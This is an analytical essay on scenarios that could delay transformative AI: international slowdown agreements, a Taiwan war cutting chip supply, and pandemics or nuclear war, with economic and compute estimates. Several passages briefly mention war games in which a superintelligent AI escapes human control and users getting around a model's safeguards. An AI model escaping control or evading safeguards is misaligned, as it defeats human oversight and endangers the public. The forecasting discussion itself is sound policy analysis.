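Limits on how far AI may exceed people would not by themselves make transformative AI late, because AI could replace most workers before reaching those limits. A perplexity limit could take effect earlier, depending on the level companies chose.

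### Politics at the end of 2026

By early August, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, so someone can sign it without wanting to slow down yet.

Governments have agreed to much less. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration on November 9. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

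In Gallup's *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), 80 percent of US adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant AI developed more slowly. It is less clear how much they care about this compared with other issues. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says that AI decided few votes in the November midterms outside some local races and ballot measures. It also says that strong AI legislation has become much more likely under the new Democratic Congress, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

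People have had more direct influence over data centers. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion in US projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei thinks this opposition is largely an outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI. Local refusals probably do little to slow AI, because a developer can build in another county and the four largest companies expect to spend over $700 billion in 2026. A national moratorium, which Senator Bernie Sanders called for in December 2025, would do more, but it would also give companies a reason to build abroad and would not restrict how they used their existing data centers.

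China's position may matter most. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that China's leaders probably don't worry much about losing control of AI and expect to win in the long run, which gives them little reason to make a deal. That could change if they saw more incidents like the Hugging Face attack, or concluded that America's lead in chips would last until superintelligence arrived.

Positions can also change quickly. Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration went from opposing nearly all AI regulation to ordering a stop to the deployment of a Claude model, because officials feared that people could get around its safeguards. His team has run about 100 war games in which players take the roles of governments, companies and AIs. In many of them, the US and China agreed on a radical shutdown, but usually too late, after a superintelligent AI had escaped.

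### Two very different slow worlds

Plan A would slow AI, but the economy would still change faster than it ever has. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, output grows by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and governments then limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work. Everyone receives a dividend, which Astral Codex Ten puts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Many diseases have cures, and robots build cheap apartments. Kokotajlo expects today's political factions to break up and new ones to form around disputes that would make little sense to people now.

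In this world, only superintelligence arrives late. Transformative AI, by Ord's definition, arrives in the early or mid-2030s, because by then AI has made far more than half of people unemployable. Someone planning a vaccine factory to open in 2036 would face almost the same problem as under a fast takeoff, but with a few more years' notice.

A full halt would keep the economy much closer to today's. Firms would still be learning to use the models they had, and AI services might get cheaper. The company in Larsen and Dean's example uses 19 percent of its compute to serve customers and 64 percent for capabilities research. If it moved all the research compute to customers, it could serve more than four times as many. Most people would probably still have jobs, and hospitals and schools would have time to catch up with the technology, much as they would on the plateau that Narayanan and Kapoor's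 view implies.

Governments, however, would know that transformative AI was possible and would work hard to prevent it. Inspectors would visit data centers, some AI researchers would have to find other work, and politicians would argue every few years about whether it was safe to resume development. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would be costly for industry and financial markets. Investors have paid for data centers because they expect better models, so a halt could set off the kind of crash that might otherwise happen when investors lose patience.

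### Could a country cheat?

Under Plan A, about 1.5 percent of existing chips would remain unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A reply in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. It would also have trouble secretly using the public expert-level AIs for its research, because auditors would monitor their use.

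Several sessions of the war games ended with the US or China running a secret project after a shutdown. Secret projects are harder to deal with under a full halt than under Plan A, whose legal projects keep improving and can stay ahead of a secret one. Under a halt, even a slow secret project would eventually overtake everyone else. Smuggling adds to the problem, because China can't prove that it has declared all its chips if it doesn't know where they are.

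The usual objection to the US acting alone is that China would win. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which train on American models' outputs and could steal American companies' algorithms. This is consistent with the six-month estimate by Scher and colleagues. A Chinese company might catch up in six months if the leader stopped advancing, and then progress much more slowly because it would have nobody left to copy.

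### The cost of waiting

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The think tank IFP would therefore slow AI only under certain conditions. It proposes that governments decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky and, if companies cross a threshold, encourage them to shift resources to other uses, such as making existing AI more widely available.

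A rough calculation shows that the disagreement depends on how much a halt would reduce the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would have prevented one in ten of those deaths, a ten-year halt would lead to around 60 million more deaths. The world has a little over 8 billion people, so the halt would save more lives than were lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. MIRI would think a halt easily meets that threshold, while someone who thinks the total danger is below 1 percent would reject a long halt. The calculation leaves out future generations and any benefit besides longer lives, and it assumes that the extra time would make AI safer.

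Plan A's supporters instead argue that people would get most of the benefits anyway. Astral Codex Ten predicts cures for cancer by 2035, far sooner than most people now expect. This argument depends on AI in the 2030s being as powerful and controllable as the scenario assumes. Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if Plan A goes ahead.

### Giving governments more control

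Any serious limit on AI would let governments decide who may use large amounts of compute and for what, and a president who wanted to be a dictator could abuse that power. Kokotajlo replies that the alternative is worse, because in a race one company or government could end up with an army of superintelligent AIs and no rival of similar strength. Plan A would have companies publish the values they train into their models, making secret manipulation harder. Scher and colleagues similarly warn that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world.

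Slowing down would not necessarily prevent this danger. In one of the AI Futures Project's games, the AIs did what people wanted, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Kokotajlo suggests that the Supreme Court or a congressional committee should be able to check the president's decisions about AI.

Ordinary people might notice little at first, because the rules would cover data centers and not laptops. But Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that if production of consumer hardware doubled, governments might have to ration consumer chips or require designs that cannot train AI. Better algorithms would bring that point closer, which is another reason a long halt depends on restricting research.

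### Agreements that lapse

Arms control agreements often end early. The US and Russia limited their nuclear arsenals for decades under the START treaties, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The US withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran about two years after it took effect. Others have held up better, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. But none of these agreements required governments to give up something that might be worth trillions of dollars a year, as an agreement to hold back AI would.

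The AI Futures Project wants to finish the work within a decade or two, because a halt lasting several decades would have to survive many changes of government in Washington and at least one change of leader in Beijing. About two of the war games ended badly because of such changes. In one, governments had restricted compute so tightly that few people could study advanced AI. Safety research made little progress, and then a new administration removed the limits.

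If companies accumulated chips during an agreed halt, the race that followed its collapse could be faster and more dangerous than the original one, as Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns. But a halt does not have to be permanent to make AI late, and one that began in 2029 and collapsed in 2041 would already have done so.

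## The view that a war over Taiwan would cut off advanced chips

A war over Taiwan could restrict computing power more abruptly than any treaty, even if nobody fighting it wanted to slow AI. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. China claims the island and has thousands of missiles within range of it. Bloomberg Economics (2026) thinks that war is probably not imminent but that the risk is rising.

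### Why AI depends on one island

TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes chips for other companies, including Nvidia and Google, that design their own. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan's share at 62 percent, but its figure is for factory capacity in 2024, so it presumably includes rival plants that the leading AI chip designers rarely use.

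The supply of AI chips is most exposed at the packaging stage, which joins the processor to its memory. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90 percent of the world's capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging method, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor output. Most of the remaining processor output went into products such as phones. In an emergency, factories outside Taiwan could make AI processors instead of phone chips, but hardly any packaging lines could switch to AI.

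TSMC's first Arizona plant could have supplied a large part of the processors for the AI chips of 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply that all those chips needed roughly 33,000 processor wafers a month, and PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)* puts the plant's output at 10,000 to 30,000. But Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* reports that the Nvidia chips made there still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

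TSMC is building a packaging plant in Arizona, but Domino Theory's *Taiwanese packaging ecosystem adjusts to AI boom* puts its completion in 2028 and good yields at least a year after that. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that only the first of TSMC's processor plants there is in production, on a 4-nanometer process. The second should start making more advanced 3-nanometer chips in late 2027, and the third should follow by the end of the decade. In Japan, TSMC makes older kinds of chip and is preparing to add 3-nanometer production, according to Wang's *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push* (2026).

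The Arizona plants TSMC had announced by 2025 should hold about 30 percent of its most advanced capacity once they are all built, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. Progress has been slow partly because American-made chips cost over 25 percent more. Taiwan also has an unofficial rule that TSMC must introduce its newest technology at home.

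South Korea and the Netherlands are also hard to replace in the chip supply chain. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, and would have to ship it from ports close to the fighting. The Dutch company ASML builds machines used to make almost every high-end chip. Its factories are far from Taiwan, but every country trying to rebuild chip production would want its machines at the same time.

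### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

In a quarantine, China's coast guard would stop and inspect ships bound for Taiwan, perhaps under a new customs rule, and let some of them through. *Report Launch* (2025) is a discussion of war games run by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In it, Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, explains that a quarantine, unlike a blockade, is not an act of war under international law. China could say it was enforcing its own laws, which would make it harder for other countries to justify using force.

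Greitens, Cooper and colleagues (2026) consider a quarantine lasting several weeks in *If China Attacks Taiwan*. American warships escort merchant ships through it, and dozens of Chinese and Taiwanese personnel die in clashes. The exercise assumes that both sides then back down. A quarantine aimed at energy could do more damage. Fox News cites an estimate that it could halve Taiwan's electricity within weeks and force the government to choose between hospitals and chipmakers.

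A blockade would try to stop nearly all traffic. CSIS ran 26 war games of a blockade, simulating up to 20 weeks. Each week, the players made decisions and a model calculated which ships were available, which got through, and how much electricity their fuel could produce. If nothing got through, Taiwan's coal ran out in the ninth week and electricity fell to 20 percent of normal. At that level, all manufacturing stops, including chipmaking, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025).

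In one war game, both sides limited their attacks and the US escorted convoys to Taiwan. The island's electricity fell to 35 percent of normal and then recovered, but more than a hundred merchant ships and dozens of warships were lost in the effort. Cancian and Heginbotham conclude in *Lights Out?* that any blockade creates pressure to escalate that is hard to contain.

CSIS also ran an invasion wargame 24 times for *The First Battle of the Next War*. The US, Taiwan and Japan usually defeated the invasion, but they lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships. Taiwan's economy was devastated even when Taiwan won. Its chip industry is concentrated around Hsinchu, next to the beaches best suited to a landing, so a successful defense might not save the factories.

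Bloomberg Economics estimated how much each kind of crisis would reduce output in its first year. It did not model a quarantine separately, and the closest case it did model was a rise in tensions short of a major crisis.

| Crisis | World | US | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened tensions | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | not given |
| Blockade lasting a year | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
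| War between the US and China | 9.6% | 6.6% | 11% | 40% (assumed) |

The economists combined the damage from missing chips, lost trade and falling financial markets. They assumed that output in industries that depend on chips would fall by the same percentage as their chip supply. In their blockade scenario, output of advanced electronics falls by 60 percent, and output of cars and home electronics falls by 30 percent. In the war scenario, output of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75 percent, and trade between the US and China stops.

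The war estimate of about $10.6 trillion could easily be too low. It leaves out the loss of Chinese minerals and magnets, and Bloomberg Economics acknowledges that a collapse in AI shares could make the financial damage worse. According to Mickle, a confidential 2022 McKinsey study for the US chip industry found that cutting off Taiwan's chips would cause larger losses, 11 percent of output in the US and 16 percent in China. But a blockade would probably end in well under a year, because both sides would be under such pressure.

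For AI, the most important difference is whether the factories survive. TSMC could soon catch up after a quarantine of a few weeks, but it might need months to restart exports after a longer blockade. After an invasion, somebody would have to replace the factories.

### A worked example

Suppose that an invasion at the start of 2028 ends chip production in Taiwan, and that the world then has 100 units of AI computing power. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year in computing power until the war, as they have since 2024, and each chip lasts five years, 61 of the 100 units will be less than a year old. Chipmakers will be adding new ones at a rate of about 93 units a year. After *t* years of war and its aftermath, for up to five years:

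stock = surviving old chips + 93 × s × t

Here *s* is the share of supply that remains. If Taiwan's share is 90 percent, *s* is 0.1, and if it is 62 percent, *s* is 0.38. In both cases, output elsewhere stays flat. The last column of the table starts from the 90 percent loss and adds rebuilding. Output stays at a tenth of its prewar rate for two years, while the new packaging plant starts up, and then doubles every year.

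| Years after the invasion | No war | 90% of supply lost | 62% of supply lost | 90% lost, then rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 108 | 134 | 108 |
| 3 | 1,560 | 113 | 190 | 122 |
| 5 | 9,770 | 46 | 176 | 148 |

Even with 90 percent of the chip supply gone, computing power hardly changes for four years, because most chips in use are new when the war starts. It then falls by half in the fifth year as the chips from the last prewar boom wear out. Real chips would not all fail at the same age, so the decline would start earlier and be more gradual. The figures in the no-war column are probably too high, since few people expect 2.5-fold growth to last until 2033.

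With rebuilding, the stock of computing power after five years would match the level it would have reached about five months into 2028 without a war. If supply then returned to its old growth rate, the world would stay a little under five years behind. If output elsewhere took five years to start growing instead of two, the gap would be nearly eight years.

Neither pace of rebuilding is certain. TSMC took five years to get its first Arizona plant into full operation (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). Later plants are going faster because the company now has local staff and suppliers. A wartime government would presumably also waive many permits. But much of TSMC's expertise is in the heads of engineers in Taiwan, some of whom might be dead or unable to leave.

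AI would fall less far behind than its hardware if research on algorithms continued. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves sixfold each year. Combined with 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power, this means computing power accounts for about a third of normal progress. On these figures, a five-year gap in chips would set AI back about a year and a half if research continued at full speed, a little over three years if it ran at half speed until chip supply recovered, and about five years if it stopped.

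Half speed seems a reasonable guess for AI progress, since researchers would keep their existing chips but could no longer increase the number of experiments they run each year. The likely delay is therefore three to five years, so transformative AI that would have arrived in 2034 would arrive between 2037 and 2039. If rebuilding is slow, the delay is perhaps five to eight years, and the arrival would be between 2039 and 2042.

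### The case that war would not slow AI much

Nearly all the large data centers are outside Taiwan and would keep running. Companies would also stop scrapping old chips and wasting computing time on products that earn little.

A government that wanted faster AI progress could redistribute existing chips. In 2025, the leading developers had about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. If the US government raised their share to three quarters, they would have three times as much without any new chips. That would make up for a little over a year of normal growth. Military funding could also keep the developers in business if a stock market crash drove investors away, so a war would not necessarily lead to an AI winter.

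Redistributing chips would provide only a one-time boost, however, and armed forces would want many of the same chips to analyze intelligence and plan operations. Some military AI would also do little to bring transformative AI closer. For example, a drone that recognizes tanks can run on a small chip, and building one requires no insight into general intelligence.

War could do more to speed up AI by removing deliberate restraints on it. A president who thought China was about to deploy better military AI would be unlikely to enforce Larsen and Dean's 15 percent cap on capabilities research. Evaluators might lose access to the leading models for reasons of secrecy, and developers might skip months of safety testing. If a treaty had been holding AI back, a war that ended the treaty could bring transformative AI sooner and with fewer precautions, despite the loss of chips.

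### Who would be ahead

The US would start with a large lead. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own chips, has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one.

But American companies rely on Taiwan to expand their stock of AI chips, while US export controls have already pushed China to make its own. If the American stock stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would catch up in a little under three years. If China's stock grew by 50 percent a year instead, it would take nearly five.

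China would struggle to grow that fast during a war. Its factories would lose Taiwanese materials and packaging, and Bloomberg Economics expects Chinese manufacturing to run about 30 percent short of chips. Chinese developers would also find it harder to learn from American models. The US would probably stay ahead for the first few years, but its leaders would know the lead was shrinking and might try to use it while they still could.

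China might not gain much by capturing TSMC's factories intact, because they need foreign machines, parts and chemicals that the US and its allies would refuse to supply. Bloomberg Economics adds that even after a peaceful unification, Washington might extend its export controls to Taiwan.

### The world after the war

People would notice the shortage of phones and cars before any change in AI. In the Bloomberg Economics report, Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that global smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80 percent once stocks run out. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) points out that companies could not simply buy different chips, because they would have to redesign software and get products certified again. AI services would become expensive, and the chips already in data centers might be worth more than before the war, while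 Nvidia would have little left to sell.

Trade would probably recover more slowly than chip production. The US and China would have spent the war cutting off trade with each other, and their allies would have taken sides. More than a fifth of the world's maritime trade passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2022, so shippers and insurers would have to decide whether the route was safe again. Countries would pay more to make essential goods at home, and poorer countries without those industries would have to compete for the goods still for sale.

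Governments would also have to replace fleets and missile stockpiles. That spending would compete with health research and foreign aid in budgets already weakened by the recession. Work with a military use, such as detecting engineered germs, might still get funding, but its results would more often be secret.

International cooperation would be harder even where both sides wanted the same thing. Chinese and American scientists would have trouble sharing virus samples. China makes most of the world's solar panels, so cutting trade would make clean energy more expensive in the US and Europe. Governments could track AI chips at home more easily because there would be few new ones, but neither side would let the other's inspectors into its data centers. Plan A, which requires the two countries to control chip supply together, would not be feasible for years.

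A cease-fire might not settle the dispute. In the invasion that Greitens and colleagues describe, China withdraws from Taiwan after losing about 100,000 personnel but keeps the small islands of Kinmen and Matsu. China would still claim Taiwan, and the US would still have reason to defend it. Bloomberg Economics assumed in its estimates that nuclear weapons would not be used, but warns that a real war would carry a significant risk of their use. That risk would continue after the cease-fire, as both countries rearmed and prepared for another Chinese invasion.

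## The view that a pandemic or nuclear war would set civilization back

AI research needs specialists, a chip supply chain that crosses dozens of borders, steady electricity, and a society rich enough to spend heavily on something it doesn't need to survive. A nuclear war or a bad enough pandemic could take away all of these without coming close to killing everyone. Smaller catastrophes might hardly slow AI.

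### Pandemics, from COVID-19 upward

The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 0.2 percent of humanity. World output fell by about 3 percent in the first year, but AI kept advancing. OpenAI published GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, in May 2020, and that November DeepMind's AlphaFold made a breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins. Researchers could work from home, and data centers needed few people on site. Carmakers ran short of chips in 2021, partly because they had cancelled orders and the factory capacity had gone to electronics companies, but the chip factories mostly kept running. If the pandemic delayed AI, it probably did so by months.

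A deadlier pandemic could kill essential workers or keep them at home. One expert told Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the collapse of civilization, that the world economy might collapse if 40 percent of people died or stopped working. Rodriguez is more optimistic. She thinks that if half of humanity died but buildings and power lines survived, the remaining four billion people could keep supplying food, water and electricity in at least some regions.

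Production of advanced chips would be harder to keep going than water or electricity, because a town can repair its own well but can't make its own chips. Suppose production depends on 50 irreplaceable suppliers, each of which independently has a 98 percent chance of staying open. The chance that they all stay open is about 36 percent. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would also leave gaps in teams of specialists. Japan and West Germany took about a decade after 1945 to regain their prewar output, even with American help and most of their skilled workers alive. As a guess, a delay of 10 to 20 years for AI seems reasonable.

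### Nuclear war and the harvest

After a nuclear war, hunger could kill more people than the bombs. Fires in the target cities might carry soot into the stratosphere, where rain couldn't wash it out, and it would dim the sun for years. Xia and colleagues (2022) combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country would have left. The table gives their six scenarios. The first five are wars between India and Pakistan. In the last, the US and its allies fight Russia, and there are also attacks on China.

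| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest war, calories from major crops fall by an average of 7 percent over the first five years, which would be a larger drop than any since records began in 1961. In the largest war, they fall by about 90 percent within three to four years.

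The last column uses the 2010 population of 6.7 billion and assumes that all international food trade stops and that people eat half of the grain they now feed to livestock. If countries instead shared food equally, wasted none of it and fed animals no crops that people could eat, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The figure of 2.5 billion therefore depends on political choices as well as on the weather.

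Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, written for a UN scientific panel, cites the rice crisis of 2007–08 as a small example of how trade bans can spread from one country to the next. It also cites Rivers and colleagues (2024), who found that continued trade and very fast adaptation might prevent most or even all of the famine deaths.

A war between India and Pakistan would not damage any leading chip factories, but Taiwan and South Korea import most of the calories they eat. If exporters kept their grain, the people who make the world's processors and memory would be short of food. A war between the US and Russia would hit AI directly, because most of the world's AI computing power is in the US. Existential Crunch predicts that industrial output would plummet in the target countries and long blackouts would follow. Frost could reach deep enough into the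 ground to disrupt drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Surviving data centers would have nobody to replace their chips as they wore out.

### The dispute over soot

*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) found much milder effects for the smallest of these wars. A team at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires as well as the climate. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometers, where weather soon removes it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. When the team instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly at 9 to 13 kilometers, the cooling was similar to what earlier studies had found. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much soot rises high enough, rather than about its effects once there.

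Alan Robock, a co-author of the famine study, and his colleagues objected that Los Alamos had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, stopped the simulation too early, and left out the heat released when moisture in the rising smoke condenses. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team answered that it had now tried a range of fuel loads and that its winds were gentle enough for a firestorm, but accepted that its treatment of condensation needed more work. Wagman and colleagues (2020) at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, modeled the same war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* and found that the outcome depends heavily on how much fuel there is to burn.

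Nobody knows how much of a modern city would burn in a nuclear war. Estimates of the chance of nuclear winter range from impossible to guaranteed, according to Existential Crunch. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists have long divided by employer, with university researchers warning of severe cooling and weapons laboratories doubting it. The laboratories have an interest in the answer because a finding of severe cooling would make a nuclear first strike look suicidal, while many of the university researchers want the world to have fewer weapons. Existential Crunch adds that outsiders can't easily get the data and code from Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories. The university research has a weakness too, because many of its studies reuse a few climate simulations. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*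 (2026), for example, relies on existing runs for 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did not settle the matter, but its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the famine study's largest war. If soot rose in proportion to warheads, the 2,000-warhead war would produce about 70 million tonnes, or less if many warheads hit missile silos instead of cities. In the famine study's model, 70 million tonnes would still leave more than 2.5 billion people without food.

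The dispute over soot matters most to AI progress if the war is regional. Without much soot, a war between India and Pakistan would devastate South Asia, cause a recession elsewhere, and perhaps delay AI by a year or two. If soot caused a global famine, the delay could easily exceed a decade. A full war between the US and Russia would stop AI research for decades with or without a nuclear winter, because it would wreck the countries that do most of the research.

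### Whether industry would return

Most people who have studied recovery expect industry to return eventually. Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that New Zealand and southeastern Australia would probably avoid direct attack and the worst of a nuclear winter, and could keep civilization going. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that humanity would probably recover even from losing 99 percent of its people, though recovery might take centuries.

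*Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*, a reply to Ord's book, disputes the New Zealand example. New Zealand imports much of its fuel and medicine, and it has no industry that could make advanced chips. A country like that could keep its schools, hospitals and parliament running for generations without getting any closer to transformative AI.

Rodriguez examined worse cases, including one in which a nuclear winter and its aftermath killed 90 percent of humanity. The 800 million survivors would have what she calls a grace period, which might last between a year and a decade, when they could live on leftover supplies while learning to farm and fish. She considers extinction very unlikely at that point.

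In a separate draft, Rodriguez assumed the survivors' descendants had returned to hunting and gathering. Farming began independently in several places once the climate settled after the last ice age, so she expects it to return quickly. Industry began only once, in Britain. That might mean it was a fluke, although the world was already so connected that industry would have spread before anyone else could invent it. Her central guess is that, if history ran again, industry would take about 10,000 years to follow farming. She then estimated how much the remains of our civilization would speed this up.

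| What differs the second time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, but fewer easy resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | 2.7 to 90 times |

Dividing 10,000 years by the bottom row gives her range of roughly 100 to 3,700 years. More pessimistic assumptions about Britain's luck give 1,000 to 33,000 years. Most of the speedup comes from institutions and values, the estimate she trusts least. Without the institutions and values row, the first range becomes about 1,100 to 18,000 years.

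Moral progress may not survive a pandemic or nuclear war. MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. If he is right, a society could regain steam engines and electricity without regaining individual rights or free inquiry. It might industrialize more slowly as a result, or just as fast under a dictatorship.

Survivors would also need energy to rebuild, and MacAskill (2022) reports that Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilization, concluded that industrializing again without fossil fuels would be difficult. A lot of these fuels remain. *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), a report that accompanies MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, puts recoverable fossil fuels at 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon and says it is hard to see how people would burn it all. Rodriguez points out that a single surface mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons of coal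 in 2018, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850. But much of the remaining fuel lies too deep for people with simple tools to reach, and survivors of a second or third collapse would have less easily mined coal than survivors of the first.

Knowledge can be lost even when the things made with it survive. The Pantheon remained standing, but for well over a thousand years builders could not make concrete as the Romans had. Modern survivors would have books, and Rodriguez counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books would help a great deal with germs, crop rotation and generators, but much less with chipmaking, because engineers learn much of that work from one another.

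Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and now labels it out of date. She has since come to think permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

### The chance of catastrophe in a given year

Estimates of the risk of nuclear war differ about tenfold. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* cites two older models that put the chance of a full-scale war at around 1 percent a year. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters estimated a 4 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and nuclear experts estimated 8 percent. Those figures come to between 0.05 and 0.1 percent a year. The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because a full-scale war that killed 360 million people and caused no famine would not meet the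 tournament's threshold.

*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the same tournament's median forecasts for a catastrophe on that scale caused by an engineered pathogen. Superforecasters put the chance at 0.8 percent and specialists in biological risk put it at 3 percent, or about 0.01 to 0.04 percent a year.

AI may be raising the biological risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts about the chance that people would cause an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test about laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model reached that level on the test in 2025, though answering questions about laboratory work is very different from doing it.

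GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result for attackers working alone. If AI enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. In the paper's model, this adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. That is less than a tenth of COVID-19's toll, and COVID-19 barely slowed AI. Most of the added biological risk is therefore too small to make AI late, and only a rare, very deadly pathogen would delay it that much.

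### What waiting adds

Even a small yearly risk adds up if AI takes a long time to arrive. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An annual chance of 0.5 percent comes to about 9.5 percent over 20 years. The lowest row of the next table roughly matches the sum of the tournament's nuclear and biological forecasts, and the highest row matches the older models of nuclear war.

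| Yearly risk | By 2040 (14 years) | Over 20 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 6.8% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 13% | 18% | 39% |

Catastrophe can thus be a result of delay as well as a cause. Suppose a treaty moves transformative AI from 2034 to 2054. With a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, there is a 9.5 percent chance that a catastrophe comes during those extra 20 years. If it would set AI back by another 50 years, the treaty's average delay is nearly 25 years instead of 20. (Transformative AI would bring dangers of its own, so the sum does not show that waiting is a mistake.)

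The yearly risk would also change over time. If AI progress plateaued, more people would have access to AI capable of helping with virology, but governments would have had longer to build defenses. A crash that emptied public health budgets would make the same pathogen more dangerous.

### When AI research resumes

Survivors of a major catastrophe would not have to reinvent AI. Thousands of copies of the main research papers would survive, some on paper, along with copies of models that anyone can now download. As long as a few computers worked, even an old model could explain how to purify water or set a bone. Rodriguez did not consider this kind of help in the draft. But drives and chips wear out, so the help would fade within a decade or two unless people could make replacements.

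Hardware would then limit how fast AI recovered. For years, governments would put electricity into pumps, refrigeration and fertilizer before data centers. Once somebody could make advanced chips again, AI might return to its old level quickly, because developers would be following existing instructions. The institutions around AI, such as outside evaluators, safety teams and treaties, might take longer to return, because they depend on particular people, many of whom could be dead, and on governments that trust one another.

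Different countries might lead the world afterward. In the famine study's worst case, most countries can feed less than a quarter of their people, but Australia has enough food, largely because it grows so much wheat. It would probably also receive huge numbers of refugees. After an engineered pandemic, survivors might ban the biology or the AI that made it possible. Rodriguez doubts that a general rejection of technology would last, because every surviving group would have to maintain it for centuries.

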